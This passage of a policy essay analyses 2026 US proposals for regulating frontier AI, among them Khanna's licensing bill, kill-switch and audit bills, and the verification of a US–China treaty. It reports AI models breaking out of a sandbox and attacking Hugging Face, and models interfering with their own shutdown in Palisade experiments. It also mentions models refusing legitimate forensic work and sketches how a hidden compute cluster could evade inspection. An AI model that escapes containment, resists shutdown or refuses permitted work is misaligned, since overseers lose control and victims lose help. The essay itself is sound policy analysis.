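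Khanna did not expect a full treaty while Trump was president, and he thought two years was too long to wait. He therefore also proposed faster, narrower steps, starting with internet security. He said attackers were already using Chinese open-weight models, which had fewer safeguards than American ones. He also relayed Amodei's warning that an AI-run botnet, a network of hijacked computers, might be able to bring down the internet in as little as six months. Khanna argued that such a collapse would hurt China as much as the United States, so Beijing had its own reason to regulate the models.

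This is the best part of his case. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, and an American safety law cannot make a developer in Hangzhou add safeguards. A company in California could spend a year making its model refuse to help hackers, and the hackers could still download a comparable model from China.

### Could anyone verify a treaty?

A country that cheats on a pause could gain the lead while its rival complies. If the two countries are three months apart, inspectors need to discover cheating well before three months are up. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges in its preamble that the treaty's stability would depend on verification.

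In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to track AI chips, check how their owners use them and limit the size of training runs. They assumed that the two governments would not trust each other. According to MIRI's *Summary*, governments would monitor any training run above 10²² operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴, one-hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Additional training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. The rules would cover any cluster with at least as much computing power as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and an executive council could approve surprise inspections by unanimous vote.

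The researchers chose such a small cluster because anything smaller would train too slowly to be very worrying. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If training achieves 40 percent of that, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need only 29 days. It would draw about 1.5 megawatts, compared with at least 100 for many new AI data centers, and could sit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors can find a giant data center from its power lines and cooling equipment, but they would need good records of chip sales to find this one.

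The limits would also have to keep falling. As training methods improve, a smaller hidden cluster can do the same damage.

Some of Khanna's principles would be much easier to verify than others. Chip records and inspections could help verify a pause on training very large models. A pause on RSI would be harder to verify because companies use the same chips to automate research and to serve customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were. Kill switches would work in data centers but not on downloaded copies, so China would probably have to stop publishing its strongest models. The House Republicans' report calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy backed by the Chinese state, which suggests that Beijing would want something substantial in return for stopping.

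Auditors would need access to each side's most valuable secrets. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models and would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. China has similar reasons to keep Americans out of its laboratories. MIRI's council needs unanimous consent for surprise inspections, so if China and the United States are its only members, either could refuse an inspection of its own territory, though refusing would at least warn the other side.

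Khanna seems to recognize that the technology for verifying an agreement is not ready, since he has proposed joint working groups of leading scientists to develop it. That work should come before any pause that relies on it. Otherwise his other four principles would depend on a fifth that is only a promise.

China also needs a reason to sign a pacing deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling," and to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both sides slow down. Chip controls could provide some of that pressure, but only if Washington is willing to relax them when China complies, which many of the Democrats who voted for tighter controls would find hard to support. Chip tracking could help verify a deal as well as enforce the controls,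 since the Chip Security Act's location checks would help inspectors count American chips abroad, though not chips made in China.

The crisis channel in the September letter would require much less of both sides. If an American model broke into a Chinese water system the way OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, officials in Washington would have to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. They would need to know whom to call, but they could do it without inspecting any data centers.

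## Why did Ro Khanna move from opposing a safety bill to proposing licenses for AI models?

In August 2024 Khanna opposed a state bill that would have let companies judge for themselves whether a frontier model was safe to release. Two years later he proposed a federal agency that would have to approve such a model before its developer trained it, and again before release. His position changed in steps, and he already held several of the views behind the 2026 proposals when he opposed the bill.

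### From technology jobs to "basic safety regulations"

Khanna came to Congress in 2017 as a supporter of the technology industry who wanted its jobs spread more widely. In 2020 he co-sponsored the Endless Frontier Act, a plan for heavy federal spending on research and regional technology centers. Congress adopted parts of it in the CHIPS and Science Act two years later.

In his statement against SB 1047, reproduced in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna said he wanted legislators to first require labels on AI-generated products, strengthen privacy law, and use antitrust law so that people did not depend on one or two platforms for information. The risks he named were misinformation, deepfakes and a wider wealth gap. He did not mention weapons or loss of human control, and his three measures would have done little about either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's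 largest business lobby, cited his August 13 statement in its letter to Newsom.

Two days later, Khanna signed the joint letter asking for a veto. He did not sign the August 19 letter in which Lofgren and Eshoo argued that state legislators should defer to Congress on this subject, so his later defense of state AI laws was less of a reversal than it looks.

By September 2025, Khanna was complaining of too little regulation. "The challenge has been, actually, we have no regulation," he said at a conference in Washington, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). He compared AI to electricity, which was useful but still needed safeguards, and called for "basic safety regulations" without saying what they should contain. He said more about work, and wanted a federal agency to hire young people for a few years so that their skills would not waste away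 while companies automated entry-level jobs. He also regretted that nobody had asked him about AI and jobs during the 2024 campaign.

Khanna opposed federal preemption of state AI laws that December, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). He argued that Congress was unlikely to pass a meaningful AI law, so blocking the states would stop the only lawmakers who were writing rules. He cited the debate over SB 1047 as an example, though he had helped defeat that bill.

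Most of the interview was about jobs. Khanna wanted autonomous trucks to carry a driver for about five years, much as highly automated planes still carry pilots, while driving jobs turned into supervision and logistics work. He reportedly said that commercial drivers were 10 percent of the workforce, which is far too high unless he was counting warehouse and other transportation workers. He also wanted to end a tax advantage for machines. An employer who pays someone $60,000 a year owes about $4,600 in payroll tax, but owes none on software that does the same work, and can deduct the cost of equipment quickly.

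In the same interview, he called himself a YIMBY, short for "yes in my backyard," and backed zoning reform and faster permits for housing. He accepted much of the abundance argument, at least on housing.

On February 20, 2026, Khanna appeared at Stanford University with Bernie Sanders, who had just met technology executives and wanted to "slow this thing down," as Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*. According to Common Dreams, Khanna agreed at an event with Sanders, possibly the same one, that AI escaping human control was "a real risk." If he said this that day, he had accepted the main premise of SB 1047 five months before the Hugging Face attack.

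### The Data Center Bill of Rights

Khanna announced his next proposal in Philadelphia, on the first stop of a Pennsylvania tour. An attendee asked whether he supported a moratorium like New York's. Cole's *Khanna proposes data center bill* quotes him as answering that it should be a "state-by-state, community-by-community decision." Some places, such as San Jose, had reached agreements with developers, and he saw no reason to stop them. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted a federal moratorium until the country had strong national safeguards for AI. Khanna treated construction as a local question and addressed model safety separately.

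Khanna introduced the Data Center Bill of Rights on August 6. Despite its name, it is a nonbinding resolution. Even if the House adopted it, a developer could still build a data center 500 feet from a school wherever local law allowed.

*Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), from Rep. Ro Khanna's office, lists the rights communities should have. They could keep data centers out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet from places such as homes, schools and hospitals. They could reject any project through a transparent local process, and the state could not overrule a county or city that prohibited one. States could also pause all new data centers until they had passed protections for electricity bills, water supplies and local control.

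The distance limit is stricter than it sounds. A circle with a radius of 2,500 feet covers about 450 acres, so one farmhouse could rule out that much land. In a suburb, the circles would overlap and leave almost no land to build on. Developers would have to look for remote sites, which would spare neighbors the noise but might need longer power lines.

A county could also refuse a project that its governor wanted, and a governor could pause projects that a county wanted, so neither could approve construction alone. Khanna wants to reform this arrangement for housing. He can reasonably say that a data center offers its neighbors much less than an apartment building does, though a county that wants the tax revenue could not approve a data center during a statewide pause.

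The resolution has many other conditions. A developer would need clean and reliable power, a written finding from the local water provider that the project was compatible with its supply, and enforceable agreements to support things like affordable housing, job training and local venture capital. Before approval, an independent report would have to estimate the project's jobs, its economic impact over ten years, and its effects on utility bills, health, rents and the price of consumer goods. An engineer can estimate noise or water use fairly well, but nobody can say with much confidence how one data center will change local grocery prices, so opponents would find plenty to dispute in that part of the report. Ezra Klein's phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" describes this list better than it describes anything in Mark Warner's tax bills.

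Some of the concern about resources depends on where data centers are built. Khanna's office cites a projection that the largest data centers could directly consume up to 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028, which is less than American public water systems supply in a single day. But a data center could still strain the supply of a town with a shrinking aquifer, which is a good argument for the resolution's water reports and for leaving the decision to people who know the aquifer.

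### The Human Control Over AI Act

On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Khanna (2026) posted five things that government "must do." He wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes. He wanted models' containment certified before release, including kill switches and a requirement for human permission before any rewriting of the model. He also called for liability and compulsory insurance for AI agents on the open internet, criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, and hearings with researchers, who would have legal protection as whistleblowers.

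The post began by wrongly saying that Anthropic's lead safety researcher had resigned and had put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent. Coxon, who resigned, did not lead the company's safety research. Evan Hubinger, its alignment lead, had not resigned, and he had put the risk above 10 percent.

By the end of the month Khanna had turned the list into the Human Control Over AI Act. He gave CNBC a summary, and Stan described the bill from CNBC's report without having seen its text. The text does not appear to be public, so important details such as definitions and deadlines are unknown.

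According to that summary, the bill would prohibit any model from improving itself recursively, or from altering its basic goals or the systems for containing it and shutting it down, unless people were involved. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would write safety rules and license both training and deployment, concentrating on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. It would also set standards for kill switches, sandboxes and air gaps (the physical separation of a computer from outside networks) and regulate the advanced chips that the laboratories use.

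The two licenses would cover different dangers. A deployment license would protect the public from a finished model, but it would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack. A training license would let the agency review a company's precautions before the model exists. Rules for sandboxes and air gaps, backed by the threat of losing a training license, would have been much more relevant to that attack.

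Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants. OpenAI took several days to notice that its models had left their sandbox, and an auditor with access to the logs might have noticed sooner. But the agents in that incident wrote tens of thousands of messages, too many for a few auditors to read, so the auditors would have to rely on software to pick out the worrying ones.

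Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for poor precautions. If it expects a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion accident, it has to charge at least $10 million a year, and a developer that halved the chance could ask for a much lower premium. This could work for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which had victims and limited costs. But insurance cannot cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, and in the worst case nobody would be alive to collect. Private insurers would not cover the whole risk of a nuclear accident either, so Congress has limited what nuclear operators owe since 1957. If Congress set no such limit for AI, insurers could block every release by refusing to sell policies.

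Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Deploying a model that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The penalties for employees seem more useful than the crime against humanity charge, since they would apply before a disaster and might give an engineer a reason to refuse an order. But they would need an exception for testing. OpenAI had removed its models' guardrails in July to measure how well they could hack, and an agency that wanted to run the same test would have to allow this.

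Khanna's ban is milder than the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Greg Casar, which would be permanent, according to MeriTalk. It is stricter than the other bills from House Democrats that summer. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). It would not require companies to get permission before building such a system. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would only have the government track self-improvement capabilities, according to Whitesides's office.

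### What happened to the 2024 objections?

| Objection to SB 1047 | Khanna's 2026 proposals |
|---|---|
| Testing methods were too immature | He no longer treats this as a reason to wait; an agency would write the standards |
| Catastrophic harms were hypothetical | He now speaks of a "civilizational extinction risk" |
| Developers could not control what users did | Developers would need insurance and would be liable for AI agents on the open internet |
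| The bill would hurt small businesses | The agency would concentrate on four large developers |
| The bill would discourage open-weight models | The summary offers no answer |
| Companies would leave California | A federal law would apply in every state |

Khanna's clearest reversal is on certification. In 2024 he signed a letter that called it "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including their privacy, Roll Call reported. In 2026 he wanted companies to get certification before releasing a model. These positions are partly compatible, because a company can show that its model has a working kill switch without knowing what each customer will do with it. Liability for AI agents is harder to reconcile with the letter, because an agent on the open internet does much of its harm or good at a customer's request.

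An agency that approves or refuses models needs a test to distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. Khanna's bill would have the agency write the standards, so the agency would have to solve the problem he had cited against SB 1047.

A federal rule addresses the objection about companies moving to Texas, but not the objections about companies moving abroad or about open weights. A developer that has published a model may not find an insurer willing to cover other people's copies. If certification requires a kill switch that works after release, the bill would in practice forbid open-weight frontier models. Khanna could defend that by pointing to the dangers of Chinese open-weight models, which he talks about often, but he would be giving up a concern that he and seven colleagues raised with Newsom.

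His 2024 call for antitrust rules is also hard to reconcile with the new bill. Google and Anthropic can pay for resident auditors and insurance and can wait for months, all of which would be much harder for a new competitor. Licensing could therefore protect the leading companies from competition. The agency's focus on those companies would help smaller firms at first, but a successful one would eventually need a license too.

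### Objections to the bill

Libertarians worry about how a banned model would be defined. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the Sanders bill would prohibit. Khanna's bill is different, but recursive self-improvement is similarly hard to define. Engineers at the leading companies already use models to write code for later models. Such use could range from an engineer requesting a few lines and checking them to the automated laboratory that Kelsey Piper described. Congress would have to say where in that range the ban begins.

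The part of Khanna's ban that covers shutdown controls is much easier to apply, because investigators can check whether a model changed its controls and whether anyone approved the change. For self-improvement, the Whitesides bill might be a sensible first step, since a regulator needs measurements before it can set a limit. A supporter of Khanna's bill could reply that a ban delayed by years of measurement may come too late, and that a temporary ban at least gives companies a reason to help the agency finish its work.

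Khanna's ban has no fixed end date in the published summary, which matters for competition with China. If self-improving AI made research 25 percent faster and Congress took a year to set up the agency, American companies would fall 2.4 months behind where they would otherwise have been, because a year of work at the old speed equals 9.6 months at the new one. That is most of the three-month lead that Sebastian Raschka estimated. If self-improvement doubled the pace, they would lose six months and could fall behind any Chinese company that kept going. Khanna replies that the United States should pursue enforceable agreements and use export controls to deter rivals. But that depends on how good the agreement is, and his bill would apparently stop American companies before one existed.

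Conservatives prefer the White House accord, which six companies signed the day after CNBC described Khanna's plan. *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (Bolt, 2026) argues that the accord promotes competitive safety measures and so does not require anyone to trust technology billionaires. Competition can reward safety when customers bear the risk and can judge the product. It gives a company much less reason to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not buying anything from OpenAI when the attack began. Khanna told his December hearing that "AI companies will not regulate themselves," according to IANS.

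Abundance liberals have reason to be uneasy about the regulators Khanna uses as models for the new agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve construction of any new reactor between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand partly explain this, but people who want more nuclear power also blame slow and expensive licensing. Aviation is a more favorable comparison because regulators approve new aircraft regularly, though they have a century of crashes to learn from. Khanna could partly answer the objection by proposing published tests and a deadline for licensing decisions, neither of which would weaken the safety rules.

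The agency would also answer to the president. Khanna complained in August that the administration had left its existing AI testing center without a permanent leader. An administration that neglected the new agency in the same way could leave companies unable to get licenses, while one friendlier to the companies could approve every application. Congress can write qualifications and deadlines into the law, but a president might still disregard them.

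### Danger, advisers, voters or ambition?

Khanna says that the danger persuaded him. The bill's contents support that explanation, since containment, air gaps and controls to stop models from roaming the internet closely match what failed in the Hugging Face incident. The timing fits less well. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack, but Khanna's resolution two weeks later was about noise, water and electricity. He published his safety plan eight weeks after the attack, once Coxon's resignation had made extinction a national subject. The incident may have changed his mind in July, but the resignation seems to have prompted him to act when he did.

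Advice from safety organizations explains what is in Khanna's bill better than why he wrote it. Khanna told CNBC that he had based it on talks with AI safety nonprofits rather than on what executives wanted, and that he hoped to "give voice to the AI safety community," as Stan reports. He named three groups. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) measures what AI agents can do without human help. Palisade Research is known for experiments in which models interfered with their own shutdown, a problem the bill's language on shutdown controls would address. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt progress toward superintelligence altogether. Khanna took up its concern about self-improvement but made the ban temporary, so he did not adopt its whole program.

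Khanna has been open about this help, which makes it easier to judge and shows whom he was listening to. In 2024 he spoke for entrepreneurs and small businesses, but their interests are much less visible in the new bill. Because he wrote it with one set of experts, the other side will probably find problems they missed.

Public anger is a good explanation for the Data Center Bill of Rights. Shortly before Khanna introduced it, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data center in their community and only 16 percent would support one, Cole reports. But Khanna represents Silicon Valley, so these were not his constituents. The poll also did not cover licenses for AI models, and people who oppose a data center nearby may have no opinion about who should approve a training run.

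Some of the pressure for safety rules came from people much closer to Khanna's district. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, had signed the July statement on pacing automated research. They had not asked for licenses, but by the time Khanna called for slower development in September 2026, many prominent people in Silicon Valley's main industry had already done so, unlike in 2024.

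The evidence that Khanna has presidential ambitions is strong. He toured Pennsylvania, a swing state where he grew up, while commentators were discussing him as a candidate for 2028. When an MS NOW host asked him after the midterms whether he was thinking about running for president, he said, "Yes, I'm thinking about it," according to VoteWiser's *Ro Khanna*, which reposts Breitbart's account. Jamaal Bowman, a former New York congressman, and the progressive strategist Nomiki Konst had just started a group called Run Ro to raise money for a campaign. Common Dreams' *Ro Khanna Allies Push Him to Declare 2028 Bid* (2026) reports that one organizer wanted the primary debate to begin from "a progressive populist perspective." In December, Otterbein (2026), in *2028's thirstiest presidential prospect*, found Democratic insiders who thought he was uniquely unapologetic about promoting himself.

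A candidate running on the party's left has good reason to attack technology billionaires, and ambition probably explains why Khanna announced so many proposals so quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) describes his five steps as one of the ways progressives were signaling that they wanted a stricter approach. Gold's sources thought that only a bipartisan Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Khanna would therefore take little political risk by proposing a bill with little chance of passing soon.

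Ambition is a weaker explanation of what he proposed. If Khanna had only wanted Sanders's voters, he could have endorsed a national data-center moratorium and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Instead, he left moratoriums to states and communities and wrote a ban that an agency could lift. He also kept telling audiences that America had to stay ahead of China, which seems unlikely to win over people who want AI development to stop. He had called for basic safety rules a year before Coxon resigned, when, by his account, reporters mostly asked him about Jeffrey Epstein.

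## What federal rules for frontier AI do centrist Democrats now support?

Centrist Democrats' main bills would require frontier developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents, hire auditors, or show the government a model before release. Some would also let officials shut down a dangerous model, but none would make a company wait for approval. Khanna's licensing bill goes further than anything centrist Democrats have proposed. The centrist proposals have come mostly from individual members. Less than three months before the midterms, the party still had no stated vision for AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026).

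### Voluntary commitments

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, invites companies to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord isn't specifically about superintelligence, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

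Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. This timetable is faster than Congress usually moves, but the commitments are voluntary, so a company can drop them and risk only its reputation and the administration's goodwill.

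Some Democratic senators think the lack of a law has also made the government erratic. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department took 18 days to fully lift the restrictions.

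In August, Senators Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff wrote to the administration about the episode, asking for clear standards written into law (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They feared that customers who could not count on American models would switch to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's stock price roughly doubled after the shutdown, but that is weak evidence because it mostly reflects what investors expected. Their better example was the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help with much of the forensic work.

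### Incident reports and emergency orders

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's Frontier Act would replace AI developers' voluntary promises with legal requirements. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers would also have to accept independent safety reviews.

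The bill's strictest provision would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a dangerous model. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. This should appeal to people who dislike veto points, since work continues unless an official can show that it is dangerous, though the power is useful only if the official learns of the danger in time.

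Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. He pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules would address the failure in the Hugging Face incident more directly than a published report would.

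Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge instead. Its secretary could order a company to slow down or shut off a system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The secretary could issue the order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. OpenAI's July attack did limited damage, so the department would probably have had to rely on the loss-of-control provision.

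A bipartisan bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for a company that lacks a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The larger fine would quickly ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, but a company with $10 billion in revenue takes in about $27 million a day and could afford to disobey for a while.

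Congress could not sensibly pass both bills as written. The Frontier Act would let federal officials restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. Lieu's bill would give the Department of Homeland Security much the same power. In an emergency, a company's lawyers could spend hours arguing that the wrong secretary had signed the order.

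### Mark Warner's 21 days

Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the government to see AI models before the public does. He made AI a defining issue of his 2026 re-election campaign in Virginia, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), and released a package of bills on July 21. The most important bill for frontier AI is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

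The bill covers any model, or combination of models, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It also covers a model that someone could modify to perform that well. Because it has no compute threshold, it would cover the efficient Claude models that may fall below California's. But companies would be less certain of their duties, because "high levels of performance" has no obvious cutoff.

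A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to develop tests to determine which models the bill covers. Its members would come from the government, the AI industry and elsewhere, and would need top-secret clearances. The board would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law, but the bill sets no deadline for the tests. Until the board finished them, a company would have to judge for itself whether the bill covered its model.

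A company would have to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center access to a covered model at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA, the country's main electronic intelligence agency, would receive everything it needed to run the model itself, including the weights, which companies guard closely. The company would also have to enter the model in a public registry before release.

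The NSA would run a secure test environment where power companies, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure could try the model against their own systems before hackers could get it. This may be the most useful part of the bill. If a new model finds a flaw in a utility's control software, for example, the utility would have up to three weeks to repair it, though that may be too short for an old system that can't easily be taken offline.

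Beyond that, the government could share "voluntary security guidance" with the developer, but it couldn't order changes or forbid the release. King & Spalding describe the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." They also point out that the bill doesn't explain what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, how a company could dispute a test result, or how its staff would take part in a classified review.

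A company that withheld access would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was on the market without the NSA's guidance. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. The minimum fine would be $36.5 million a year, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than a day and a half, but the bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more. The withdrawal requirement would not work for open-weight releases.

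An abundance liberal should find this rule easier to accept than a license. The waiting period is fixed, so an understaffed agency could not extend it by falling behind. The United States would also lose little of its research lead over China, because the bill applies only to release and a company could use the new model to help build the next one during the 21 days. But a rule that applies only to release, whether a waiting period or a license, would not cover most of what happens inside a company.

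The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may be tempted to keep a flaw secret and use it. The bill would require a review of how the government decides whether to disclose such flaws, according to Senator Warner's office. A second full copy of a company's weights would also give thieves another place to steal them.

Warner's other incident-reporting plan is modest, since companies and researchers would send reports to a federal database only if they wished. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the senator's office, compares the system to safety reporting in aviation. Pilots report their mistakes because doing so protects them from some punishment, and the industry learns from near misses. But aviation also has compulsory accident reporting, and an AI company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing incident.

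The package also includes the AI AGENT Act, which is more about competition. It would require large online platforms to give access to trusted AI agents that shop, book travel or manage accounts for a user. Those agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of them. Warner wants startups to be able to compete with the biggest companies in this market.

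### Audits and licenses

An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan, which a one-time test of a model can't do. The Frontier Act requires independent audits, and under the White House accord, the six companies hire auditors voluntarily. Zoë Baird, who formerly ran the Markle Foundation, which works on technology policy, wants Congress to go further right away and require reviewers who work inside the companies (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, 2026).

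Parekh reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for something similar, modeled on the examiners who work on site at large banks. Amodei would also let the government block a training run if a model was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Parekh calls this close to a license to train. Amodei is therefore asking for stricter rules than Warner, Trahan or Lieu has proposed. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence the same day, but named no government role in enforcing them.

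| Instrument | Main proposal and its Democratic sponsors | Could the government stop a model? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | White House accord; no Democratic sponsor | No | None in law |
| Transparency and incident reports | Frontier Act: Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| Emergency shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu | Yes, after a covered incident | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
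| Access before release | Secure AI Development Act: Warner | No | At least $100,000 a day |
| Independent audits | Frontier Act: same sponsors as above | Only through the bill's emergency power | Same as for the Frontier Act |
| Licensing | Human Control Over AI Act: Khanna, an economic populist | Yes, by refusing a license | Includes criminal penalties |

### The commission and the New Democrats

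House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries launched the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025 to develop a common position among House Democrats. Its co-chairs were Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined them because of their committee posts, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). The commission was to spend 2026 building expertise with companies, other interested groups and the House committees.

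The clearest public position of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy so far is its rejection of the draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June. Its three co-chairs wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted thought it couldn't serve as the basis for productive dialogue. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing more sweeping rules.

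That split had narrowed by September. Lieu and Foushee joined Trahan, Don Beyer of Virginia and six others, three of them Republicans, in a letter asking House leaders to act on AI at once. Gottheimer did not sign it. The letter says that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). It calls for more oversight, security and transparency but doesn't endorse a particular bill.

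Gottheimer's position on testing and audits is less clear than Lieu's. He signed the commission's demand for something stronger than the June draft and has sponsored controls on chip smuggling, but we cannot tell from either what he would require of an American developer.

The New Democrat Coalition has written more about growth than about catastrophic risk. Its innovation agenda promises openness, competition and benefits for workers, such as lower energy bills and cheaper health care. Sam Liccardo, who leads the coalition's technology working group, presented an AI strategy in 2025 that included a visa for startup founders and more money for research. In *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy*, he told Axios that the Trump administration was "the most anti-innovation administration in American history", citing its policies on immigration, tariffs and research.

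By the time it published *New Dems' American Promise*, the New Democrat Coalition was also demanding that data centers pay for their own energy. Many of its members have gone further as individuals. Trahan and Peters, for example, sponsored the Frontier Act, but their sponsorship doesn't commit the rest of the coalition to federal audits.

### Where the likely 2028 candidates stand

The party's next presidential nominee could change these positions. In late 2025 Democrats were already divided between those who wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win jobs and those who were more skeptical, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025).

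In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible 2028 Democratic candidates about Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on AI. About half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not respond (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Only Ro Khanna and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had expressed any support for pausing data centers. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, asked what would come after a pause. He wanted faster permits and a requirement that technology companies pay for grid upgrades. Centrists in Congress later voted for similar measures.

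Of the possible candidates, Newsom has the longest record on frontier models. He vetoed one safety bill and signed another. Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator, signed the August letter requesting a law on evaluating frontier models, but the letter does not commit him to Warner's 21 days or to any power to block a release.

Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, has worried about AI for longer than most of them but has said less about remedies. Inskeep reports in *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI* that in 2025 he doubted regulation would be enough and was concerned about the growth of a power that democratic government could not control. Buttigieg has also written that the coming fights won't be about whether to be for or against AI, so he could still support anything in the table above.

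The Axios survey came out two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A candidate who considered AI safety a minor issue in August would have had good reason to reconsider by the end of September.

### Would existing law be enough?

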